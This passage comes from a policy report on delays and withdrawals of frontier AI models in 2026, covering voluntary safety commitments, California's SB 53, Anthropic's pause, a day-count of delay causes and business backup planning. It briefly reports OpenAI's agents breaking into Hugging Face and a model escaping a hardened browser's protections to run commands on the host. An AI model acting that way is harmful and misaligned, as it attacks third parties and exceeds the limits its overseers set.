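Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions a promise about when a company may release a model, and none of the new deadlines concerns a release. The controls apply during training and deployment, but the published summaries contain no requirement to complete an audit between the two.

Suppose an auditor tells a developer in February 2027 that its monitoring misses one in ten hacking attempts, and the developer plans to launch a new model in March. The board committee should ensure that the company fixes the fault. As these reports describe the commitment, the committee could apparently either postpone the launch or let it proceed during the repair. The Joint Commitment could therefore delay releases by bringing problems to directors' attention, but customers cannot estimate from it how often or for how long.

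### How a promise becomes enforceable

A developer can unintentionally turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, most directly through state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a large developer copies the four layers of the Joint Commitment into its framework and then ignores them, California's attorney general can sue. SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

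The signatories might achieve the same result by agreeing on standards at their regular meetings. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A standard that six leading developers had agreed on would be a strong candidate for such a practice, though a company could still explain that it follows the standard only in part.

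This route has a large gap because state law punishes a developer for breaking its current commitment but lets it adopt a weaker one. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a revised framework, so a company could drop a promised audit one day and release a model the next, before publishing the change.

A broken promise can also lead to a case under consumer-protection law, which the FTC enforces nationally and attorneys general enforce in their states. In general, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that announces plans to hire an auditor, but fails because negotiations collapse, has probably not deceived anyone. The case against it is much stronger if it later tells customers that an auditor checks its models when it has none. The law is therefore more effective against false descriptions of what a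 company does now than as a way to make it carry out its plans.

The remaining way to enforce voluntary commitments is through contracts. The Joint Commitment would probably be hard to enforce as a contract, because everyone involved describes it as voluntary and the companies don't seem to have received anything definite in return. But a bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep an external auditor for the length of the contract. If the developer dismissed the auditor, the bank could end the contract or claim damages. A federal agency could ask for the same term when it buys AI services, which would give the government a legal claim that the Joint Commitment does not.

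Published promises may also matter in negligence cases. If a model causes harm, a plaintiff can cite the safeguards the developer promised as evidence of what reasonable care required. Because of this risk, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, although the claims Duball describes rest on a California computer-fraud law, not on a broken promise.

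All of these routes involve somebody suing after a breach, so they affect release dates mainly through a company's fear of being sued.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic went further on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. A second essay, published on 30 November, announced three steps that affect different stages of a model's life cycle.

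Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

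Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research into making AI more capable.

Customers will notice the release pause first. It depends on the state of the filters and has no fixed end date, so a business waiting for the next Claude model can't plan for a specific date. The training delay affects a future model, whose release might slip by the full six weeks, or by less if Anthropic can shorten later stages. The 14-day wait would slow work on a model's successor but need not delay customers, since Anthropic could in principle sell the model while its own researchers wait to use it.

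The training delay could make Anthropic's customers wait six weeks longer and hardly affect the wider danger from AI, because rival developers can keep training their own models. The delay could still be well worth it if it prevents a theft of the model's weights, and rivals may copy the practice. Mowshowitz is less hopeful about copying, arguing that Anthropic's own standard is "still woefully inadequate" and that companies that match it would not be safe enough either.

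Anthropic made these decisions itself, but the government had given it a commercial reason to strengthen its filters before launching anything new. In June, officials took Fable 5 off the market because of a weakness in its filters. Amodei does not give that removal as the reason for the delay in training.

### Whether promises make releases easier to predict

Voluntary commitments have some advantages while Congress has passed no law on the subject. Customers learn from them what a developer has promised in writing to do, such as hire an auditor by 31 December. If lawmakers later turn the four layers into a statute, companies that already have them will adapt quickly. Developers can also revise a voluntary standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law, which is useful when models change every few months.

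A developer such as Anthropic now has to keep track of its own safety policy, its commitments to the Commerce Department, the August framework, the state laws and the Joint Commitment. Several of these cover outside testing, but they use different wording and attach different consequences to a breach. The Joint Commitment adds terms such as "minimum internal standards" that each company must interpret for itself. A company can use its own interpretation until an official, an attorney general or a plaintiff proposes a different one.

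Each view is right about some commitments, depending on how they are worded. A promise to do a specific thing by a specific date, which outsiders can verify, makes a company more predictable. Two of the December deadlines come close to that. Outsiders can learn a company's intentions from a promise to maintain good controls, or to pause until filters improve, but not its schedule.

Developers would benefit most if officials gave weight to a clean audit. The invented developer in the earlier examples loses $20 million for each week it waits and $500 million if it is forced to withdraw its model. When the risk of withdrawal was 30%, its best choice was to wait four weeks, at an expected cost of $110 million, compared with $150 million for releasing at once. It could instead spend two weeks on an external audit and then launch. If a clean result persuades officials to leave the model alone 90%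 of the time, the expected cost falls to $90 million ($40 million for the wait and $50 million for the remaining risk). If officials ignore the audit, the risk stays at 30% and the expected cost rises to $190 million.

The audit is therefore the best of the three choices only if it brings the risk below 14%. Mascellino and Duball describe duties only for the companies, and neither reports any promise by the government to treat an audited model differently, so a developer would have to guess how much its auditor's approval would lower the risk.

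## How much of the delay in 2026 came from uncertain rules

An export-control order, an official request and the developers' own decisions all kept frontier models from customers in 2026. Clearer rules would bring new models to customers sooner if unclear rules caused most of the delay, but might change very little if security concerns did.

### What counts as delay

The delay to a model is the time between when the developer would otherwise have released it and when it was actually released. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 1 May, but officials ask it to wait and it launches on 15 May. If its engineers found a fault in the meantime that would have held the model back until 10 May anyway, the request delayed the launch by five days rather than 14.

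Outsiders know when a model was released but rarely when it would have been released without uncertainty about the rules, because developers seldom publish their launch plans and the plans often slip. In late July, 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch and that Google would release it "as soon as it's ready". The model was by then at least 26 days late. Google's statement could be consistent with a disappointing test, a shortage of chips or talks with the federal government.

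Counting from the date a model first works would not show how much of the delay came from uncertain rules, because a developer can spend the time before release on tests and safeguards it would have wanted under any rules. When GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the start-up MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI's staff were using its successor, GPT-6 Astra, weeks before that model launched.

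Withdrawals after launch should be counted separately from delays, because customers have already built the withdrawn model into their work. During a delay, customers still have whatever they were using before.

### The main releases

The table covers the main American releases of the year. A dash means that the information is not established, not that there was no restriction or no testing.

| Model | Limited access from | General release | Government involvement made public | Main reason for the restriction |
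|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Never planned for this model | Briefing before launch; objection to wider access on 30 April | Developer's decision on safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | No separate preview | 9 June; withdrawn 12 June, restored 1 July | Testing before launch, according to Anthropic's side | Export-control order |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | Testing by CAISI during the preview | Official request |
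| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned for the days after 3 September | Voluntary review, confirmed by OpenAI's chief executive | Developer's decision on safety and security |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | September | – | – |
| Gemini 4 | Varies by version | Autumn, version by version | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | November | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 | – | November | – | – |

The autumn releases are hard to judge because the month a model came out doesn't show when the developer had planned to release it. Google has also released Gemini 4 in stages. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that one version, Hydrogen, entered preview in the company's CodeMender tool on 19 November. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes a scheme that gives some defenders, such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies, early access to advanced models. Google says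 this is to give them a head start on attackers. That sounds like a company's own security policy, but the federal framework also provides for trusted partners to get models early, so an outsider could easily mistake one for the other.

### The Mythos preview of April

AWS, Anthropic's cloud partner, announced the restricted preview on the day it began, in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), he writes that Anthropic restricted access so that the whole software industry could prepare for a model this good at finding security flaws.

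Strictly speaking, Mythos Preview was not delayed, because Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by WaveSpeedAI, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone, and the public did wait 63 days for one, from 7 April to the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June.

Better safeguards seem to have ended the wait. On 28 May Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on them and expected a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Federal policy was then about as unpredictable as at any point that year, because President Trump had called off the signing of his executive order a week earlier. Anthropic still launched Fable 5 twelve days after its announcement, without waiting for the review procedure that the June order had promised for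 August.

Officials are more likely to have delayed the preview's expansion. The White House's objection could have delayed it by at most 33 days, until Anthropic admitted more organisations on 2 June, and it affected only those waiting to join. The delay it caused might be much shorter, because Anthropic was also working with its existing partners and others during that time.

### The slower road to GPT-6 Astra

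Astra is the clearest case of a developer slowing itself down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor more of their activity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

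Astra was not involved in the break-in, but its own test results soon gave OpenAI another reason for caution. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, the night before, it had concluded it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy required stronger safeguards before work could continue normally. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

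By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. A spokesperson quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) said the release had slipped "a certain number of weeks", first because everything stopped after the Hugging Face attack and then because OpenAI took extra time over safety. OpenAI did not give the original date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

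Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that federal officials had also reviewed Astra. He called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." This is the clearest public sign that a particular model has been through the federal procedure, though he gave no dates.

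The review may not have delayed Astra's release at all. Officials explained the new framework to companies on 4 August, and a full 30-day review starting that day would have ended on 3 September, when the first customers got Astra. OpenAI was working on its safeguards throughout that period. The dates would also fit if OpenAI had finished that work in mid-August and then waited for officials, but its account of continuing tests and repairs makes that less likely.

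### Counting the days

| What customers waited for | Period | Days | What began the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generally available model of the Mythos class | 7 April to 9 June | 63 | Developer's decision |
| A wider Mythos preview | 30 April to 2 June | 33, within the 63 above | Official objection |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | Official request |
| First customer access to Astra after the announced slowdown | 7 August to 3 September | 27 | Developer's decision |
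| Return of Fable 5 after its withdrawal | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | Export-control order |

These periods total 103 days, excluding the withdrawal and the overlapping wait for the wider preview. Delays that began with a developer's own decision account for 90 of those days. The proportion is only a rough guide, because Anthropic was building a new product during much of its 63 days and OpenAI had already lost time on Astra before 7 August. But even if either figure were fairly far off, official requests would still not be the main cause of the waiting before launch.

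The withdrawal of Fable 5 is different because all 19 days of it resulted from a government order. It was shorter than the wait for Astra but probably did more damage per day.

An agreed review may have taken up part of Astra's 27 days, but no such review is known to have delayed a release on its own. Computing capacity had a small, well-documented effect. OpenAI planned a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol for July, running on Cerebras chips, and at first limited it to selected customers while it added capacity. OpenAI announced this in the same post as the preview that officials had requested, so the model had two restrictions with unrelated causes.

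### Whether the rules were unclear

Uncertain rules delayed releases only if the rules were unclear, developers changed their timing for that reason, and clearer rules would have led to earlier releases. There is plenty of evidence that the rules were unclear, at least from late April onwards.

GPT-5.6 is the best example, because officials were still designing their review procedure when OpenAI was ready to show the model to customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI attributed the restricted launch to this interim period. The company wanted a "repeatable process" for later models, which suggests it did not think it had one.

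The White House completed the procedure in August but did not disclose the testing metrics or the date on which companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). That week, Axios found that even briefed companies were still unsure how to approach the government, how long a review would take and who would have access to their models. A developer would need to know these things before it could schedule a review.

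The rules on withdrawing a model were also unclear, because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass of its filters was.

The original Mythos restriction gives this premise little support. Anthropic was legally free to launch the model in early April and chose not to.

### Whether uncertainty changed the timing

Anthropic and OpenAI would have held their models back even if they had known exactly what officials wanted. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April because of what the model could do to other people's software, and OpenAI slowed Astra because its own tests triggered its own policy.

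Both companies had reason to present their decisions as caution rather than fear of the Commerce Department, because caution sounds better. This was especially true of OpenAI, whose agents had attacked another company a few weeks earlier. But the White House official also described the Astra delay as OpenAI's plan, so that explanation does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra and did not restart its big frontier run until 28 August. It would have had little reason to do this if it had only been waiting for permission to sell a finished model.

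Uncertain rules do not explain the withdrawal of Fable 5 well either. Anthropic was responding to an order rather than waiting for clearer rules, though doubts about what the letter covered may have widened the shutdown.

Uncertain rules explain only part of the GPT-5.6 delay. Officials made a request because they were concerned about the model's abilities. The unfinished procedure helps explain why they asked for a preview with no published end date, and perhaps why OpenAI agreed.

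Uncertain rules may also have delayed the wider Mythos preview. Anthropic knew that the White House objected, but there was no published test for its new partners to pass, so the company may have spent some of the 33 days finding out what would satisfy officials.

### Whether clearer rules would have meant an earlier release

OpenAI's 13-day preview is the only restriction before a general launch for which it is an open question how much of the delay came from uncertain rules, and it is unclear when OpenAI would have launched without the request. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. If those two weeks began on 26 June, they would have ended on 10 July, a day after the actual release, so the request may not have delayed the launch.

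OpenAI's own announcement is less definite, saying only that human experts would keep trying to defeat the safeguards during the preview, which they could also have done after a general release. OpenAI would also have had little reason to complain about the arrangement if it had planned to wait until July anyway. The request therefore probably caused most of the 13-day delay, although OpenAI may have used some of that time for changes it would have wanted anyway.

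Whether clearer rules would have avoided those days of delay depends on what the rules required. The procedure in the June order, applied at full length, would have been predictable but slower than what happened. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, according to Axios. If a 30-day review had begun on that date, it would have ended on 12 July, three days after GPT-5.6 reached the public. Trusted partners would have received the model only then, and everyone else later.

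A clear rule would have helped more if OpenAI had known it in the spring. OpenAI would have had to submit GPT-5.6 by 13 May to give it to partners on 12 June and the public on 26 June. Outsiders were testing some version of the model for months before launch, so OpenAI might have been able to meet that date. But officials later asked companies to submit models as close to release as they could, and a mid-May version might have been too unfinished for a useful review.

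The government would also have had to start earlier. Disputes within the administration delayed the June order by weeks, but signing it on 21 May as planned would still have been too late, because the 60 days for designing the procedure would have run until 20 July. If Trump had signed the same order on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, the deadline would have fallen on 6 June, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 launched.

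Smillie reported that Altman had expected the next review to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. Altman's description of Astra's review eight weeks later is consistent with that expectation, and with the pattern in medical devices, where later applicants had an easier time. His description is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI's own safety work would have hidden any trouble with the review.

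Clearer rules could have prevented all, some, or none of Fable 5's 19 days offline. If officials had published a severity scale and Amazon's finding had scored low on it, the model could have stayed online while Anthropic improved the filter. If the finding had scored high, even a well-written rule might have required a shutdown while Anthropic trained the new filter. The government later accepted an imperfect fix, which makes it more plausible that the model could have stayed online, but does not prove that officials would have set such a lenient standard in advance.

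Unclear rules can therefore plausibly explain up to 13 days of waiting for GPT-5.6, up to 19 days without Fable 5, and part of the wait for a wider Mythos preview. They explain little or none of the two longest waits for a new model. Clearer federal rules would have affected those two waits only by changing what the developers considered safe.

### Delays that leave no public trace

These figures include only delays that somebody announced or leaked. If a developer moved a launch from August to October on its lawyers' advice, and nobody outside the company knew about the August date, the model would appear to be on time. The figures also leave out features that a company quietly drops because it can't tell how officials would react.

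Safety decisions can also go unseen by the public. An unreleased OpenAI model that the company has never publicly named played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Forlini. If the attack had remained secret, outsiders might never have known the model existed. The training runs that OpenAI held back in August could also have delayed a later product, and customers would be unable to trace that delay to a pause months earlier.

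Caution can weaken a product as well as delay it. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. At launch, the model refused advanced security work such as writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised defenders less restrictive access in the following weeks, so security teams that needed those abilities had to wait past the launch date. If uncertain rules make a company more cautious, it could likewise release a model on schedule but with stricter filters.

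Developers can also make up time by testing less, which an outsider looking only at launch dates would miss as well. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

OpenAI released three versions of its leading model in about five months, which suggests that any hidden delay was not enormous. GPT-5.6 came out in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, while the federal framework was either unfinished or secret. OpenAI might still have moved faster under clear rules. Smaller developers may have had a harder time, and their postponed launches get far less press coverage.

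### Whether state laws moved any date

Only one of the three state frontier laws, California's SB 53, was in force in 2026, so state law could have affected that year's releases only through SB 53 or through companies preparing early for the other two. When OpenAI explained the timing of GPT-5.6 and Astra, it mentioned its own safeguards and, for GPT-5.6, the federal government, but not state law. This is fairly good evidence that state law didn't delay those two models, but it doesn't show whether state law delayed releases at other companies.

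Paperwork does not appear to have delayed Astra's release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day the first customers got the model, as California allows. On 9 September it added to the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected health results that had come from a misconfigured evaluation. If OpenAI had been delaying the launch until its documents were perfect, it would presumably have made those changes before release.

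SB 53 could have affected Astra indirectly, because it binds large developers to their published safety frameworks. Launching Astra without the safeguards required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might have broken state law as well as company policy. But OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, long before California passed SB 53, and nothing the company has said suggests that it followed the framework for fear of a lawsuit.

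SB 53 may still have made it harder for OpenAI to back out of its own policy. Axios reports that in February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models became too capable to control, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. OpenAI could have rewritten its policy in August, but SB 53 would have required it to justify the change publicly. If that helped to hold Astra back, the cause was a published and fairly clear rule that OpenAI had mostly written itself.

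## How businesses plan when access to a model is uncertain

A business may face a delayed release, the sudden loss of a model, or a competitor with earlier access, and a precaution against one of these problems may be useless against the others. Businesses that waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 could keep using the models they already had. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 had to replace the model on a Friday night. A security company outside Project Glasswing kept everything it was using, but some of its competitors had Mythos two months before Anthropic sold anything similar to the public.

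### How the risks differ from an ordinary outage

In July, Fable 5 stopped working properly in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub traced the problem to its model provider, reported on 30 July that it was fixed, and promised an analysis of the cause (*Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors*, 2026). In an outage like this, the supplier wants to restore the service and is free to do so. Customers can protect themselves by running the same model in another region or through another cloud company.

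That protection fails when a government orders the model withdrawn. On 12 June, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Anthropic had no technical fault to fix and could not promise a date for the model's return.

A delayed model disrupts only the plans that relied on it, but customers go without its improvements while they wait. OpenAI described Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business that was spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could have moved all that work to Terra at once would have saved $5,000 a day, or $65,000 over the 13-day preview. Most businesses would have lost less, because they would have spent part of that time testing Terra anyway.

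If a new model fixes a known fault, delaying its release also leaves customers with that fault for longer, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Smaller companies may have to take engineers off other work to get around the fault.

Hayes and colleagues note that a delay doesn't usually change who is ahead, because competitors are all waiting together, but it does if one of them has early access. The others may not notice, since their own systems work as well as before. A second supplier won't help them if only one developer has a model with the ability they need.

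Businesses can lose access to a model because of a supplier's decision as well as government action. On 31 July GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six models from Copilot on 1 September, and suggested replacements. OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, a code editor, after SpaceX bought the company that makes it. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI gave the longest notice in the contract.

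| Event | Notice to customers | Who could restore access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 errors in Copilot, July | None | The model provider, by fixing the fault |
| Retirement of six Copilot models | 32 days | GitHub, though it offered replacements instead |
| End of OpenAI's supply to Cursor | 76 days | OpenAI |
| Export-control order on Fable 5 | A few hours at most | The Commerce Department |

A company with only a few hours' notice before losing access to a model can only switch to a replacement it has already tested, while 76 days' notice gives it time to choose a replacement, test it and retrain its staff.

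### What customers did in June

GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on 12 June. GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement telling customers that the other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, still worked. AWS gave its customers the same advice. Many customers could therefore switch to an older model from the same developer that evening, with some loss of quality.

In *Total Recall*, the analyst firm Forrester says it thinks few businesses suffered serious harm, since most were still testing Fable 5 and had not yet built it into their products. This judgement is not based on a count of losses, but it is plausible because the model had been on sale for only three days.

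Privacy concerns had also slowed adoption. Anthropic kept customers' prompts and Fable 5's answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, so GitHub left the model off for business customers until an administrator accepted this retention. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS advised customers to use Fable 5 in separate projects, away from their main systems. Companies that followed this advice to protect their data also faced less disruption when the model became unavailable.

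Security teams had more reason to complain, because the suspension cut into the time they had to prepare before attackers could make full use of similar models. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. Bloomberg counted more than a hundred signatories to the open letter against the order, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google. The signatures don't show how much work or money the signatories lost because of the suspension.

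The order could have caused even more trouble for companies with foreign staff. Suppose an American bank's internal coding tool sends requests to Fable 5, and an Indian engineer in the bank's New York office uses the tool without knowing which model it uses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such indirect use could count as an export. Gloster expected broad restrictions to split teams and push people towards less visible workarounds. The bank would not have had to separate its staff in June, because Anthropic had cut off everyone.

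During the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, approved partners could use the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Quartz (2026). Other customers mostly had to wait. Sam Altman wrote on X that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted by SmarterX). The post is further evidence that customers were waiting because of the government's request and not because of OpenAI's own testing.

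### Whether customers moved to other suppliers

Foreign companies had the most obvious reason to look for alternatives. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture, as saying that "almost nobody" had taken the idea of an American cut-off seriously before June. Warner also said that Europe had no ready alternative. On 22 June, Reuters reported that large European companies were speeding up their efforts to use several providers (Marchandon, *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*).

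Some large companies already use models from several suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. These examples are good evidence that large companies can work this way, but weaker evidence that the withdrawal of Fable 5 made them do so, because companies choose different models for many reasons, including price.

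Researchers interviewed by Raconteur thought most European businesses still cared more about performance and cost than about independence from American suppliers. The German software company SAP argued in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable".

The available survey figures are not enough to establish how businesses plan for uncertain access to models. CUDO Compute, which sells cloud computing, found that 46% of British organisations felt pressure from geopolitical instability to keep AI work in their home market, and that 43% still put cost and performance first. Birchall does not give the sample size or the survey method. The questions were also about where companies run their AI, which does not establish whose models they use, because a company can run an American model in a British data centre. Asking the same companies about their suppliers before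 and after June would be much more useful, but no such survey appears to have been published.

Businesses have also turned to Chinese models, many of them open-weight. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window as* describes a surge in their use but attributes it to companies trying to cut costs. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, one of these models, came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of agentic work, at about a fifth of the cost. Opus 4.8 never went offline, so a business that switched from it to GLM-5.2 was saving money or insuring against a wider cut-off.

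Forrester warns that buying from a European or Chinese provider replaces dependence on one government with dependence on another. This is less true of an open-weight model that a company runs on its own computers, because nobody can switch that copy off remotely. A government could still ban the company from using it, and the company would have to pay for the computers and secure the model itself.

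### What the precautions cost

#### A second model and the means to switch

The most direct precaution is to keep a second model that the company has tested on its own work. An insurer that uses AI to read claims might run a thousand old claims through both models each month and compare their mistakes. It would have to pay for the tests and for someone to examine the results, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. The backup may also become unavailable, as six models did in Copilot in September.

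An older model from the same developer is the cheapest backup, and it would have been enough in June. It would not help against a measure aimed at the whole company, such as the Defense Department's attempt to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. To protect against that, a business needs another developer's model or an open-weight model.

To switch models quickly, a company also needs a layer of software between its products and the model, so that engineers don't have to rewrite each product. The engineers must first find every place where a product depends on a particular model. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check for systems that automatically adopt a developer's latest model, since these could have started using Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. Other dependencies are inside purchased software, and Forrester recommends asking suppliers which models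 their products use and whether they have tested backups.

Instructions that work well with one model may produce worse answers from another, even when both run behind the same software layer. There can also be legal obstacles to switching. A hospital that has promised patients that only one named company will process their records can't send those records to another company when its usual model is offline. It needs to settle such questions when it chooses the backup.

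Cursor offers models from several developers, so losing OpenAI's models hurt it less than it would hurt a company with one supplier. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*, though the chief executive had an obvious interest in playing down the loss.

#### Contracts

A contract can't keep a model online when the government orders the developer to withdraw it. Most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). A customer that loses a model this way may therefore have no claim for damages.

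A large customer can still try to negotiate what happens if access is suspended. It could ask for prompt notice, a refund of prepaid fees, a substitute model at no higher price, and the right to end the contract if the suspension lasts more than, say, two weeks. The provider may charge more in return. A small business that accepts standard terms online probably can't get any of this.

Businesses have more control over what they promise their own customers than over their access to a model. If a software company had guaranteed in its contracts that its product would run on Fable 5, it could have been in breach on 12 June without being able to recover anything from Anthropic. Hayes and colleagues advise companies not to make commitments that assume a new model will be available on its first day.

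The law gives limited help to businesses that lose access to a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to switch, but not those whose provider stops serving them. Regulators may also add to customers' duties. Mishcon de Reya expects them to ask banks, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure how they would cope without their main AI supplier.

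#### Staged adoption and records of nationality

A company can adopt a new model in stages, perhaps starting with internal research, then moving to work that staff check, and only later using it in products. That way, little depends on the model if officials withdraw it in the first week. However, the company misses out on some of the model's benefits while it waits, and staged adoption doesn't protect it from a withdrawal a year later, when it uses the model throughout its work.

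Greenberg Traurig suggests working out which foreign nationals can reach a frontier model, directly or through other software. Forrester says developers might eventually have to collect citizenship details from customers. This would be expensive and intrusive, and a company's lawyers, personnel managers and security staff would have to agree on what to collect and who could see it.

Such records would not have helped a customer in June. They would help only if a developer built a service that could accept a customer's records and block particular people. Until then, a company without other export-controlled work would probably do better to spend the money on a backup model.

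### An invented example

A hypothetical online retailer uses a frontier model to answer customers and handle returns. Losing access to the model would cost it $50,000 a day in lost sales and extra staff. If the loss lasted 18 days, as the export controls on Fable 5 did, it would cost the retailer $900,000.

The retailer can maintain a tested backup from another developer for $120,000 a year. The backup is slightly worse, so it would prevent only 80% of the loss, or $720,000. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the yearly chance of such a loss is above 120/720, or about 17%.

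| Situation | Extra loss the backup avoids | Yearly cost of the backup | It pays if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $720,000 | $120,000 | 17% |
| The loss of access lasts only five days | $200,000 | $120,000 | 60% |
| The backup avoids only 40% of the loss | $360,000 | $120,000 | 33% |
| An older model from the same developer would already avoid 60% at no extra cost | $180,000 | $120,000 | 67% |
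| The backup also saves $60,000 a year during ordinary outages | $720,000 | $60,000 after that saving | 8% |

The older model makes the largest difference. If the retailer expects the government to withdraw only the newest model, as in June, it should probably rely on the older one rather than pay for a second developer. A second developer is worth paying for if the retailer fears losing all of its current supplier's models, or if it has frequent ordinary outages.

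The retailer can't estimate the chance of a withdrawal with much confidence, because it has only one event to go on. Of five leading American developers, one had to withdraw a public model in 2026, which suggests a yearly chance of one in five (20%) for each developer, slightly above the 17% threshold. If the retailer also counts 2024 and 2025, when the government ordered no such withdrawal, the chance falls to one in fifteen (about 7%), and the backup would no longer be worth its cost.

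The threshold also applies only if the retailer is indifferent to risk. A small company that could not survive a $900,000 loss might sensibly buy the backup when there is a 7% chance of that loss, just as people insure their houses against unlikely fires. A very large retailer could bear the loss.

### Whether early access favours large firms

A business with a backup still can't do what a competitor is already doing with a model that isn't on sale. Organisations, including security companies, spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

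Large firms have several advantages in competing for access. They can afford lobbyists and secure facilities, and they often already do business with the developer. AWS, for example, sells Anthropic's models and took part in Project Glasswing, an experience it described in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Large foreign companies were not necessarily excluded. Sakamaki (2026), in *Japan, US tackle AI cyberthreats as megabanks prepare to access Mythos*, reported in May that three major Japanese banks were about to get the model. Leicht argues that start-ups, companies that install and connect other firms' systems, and allied countries are more likely to be left out.

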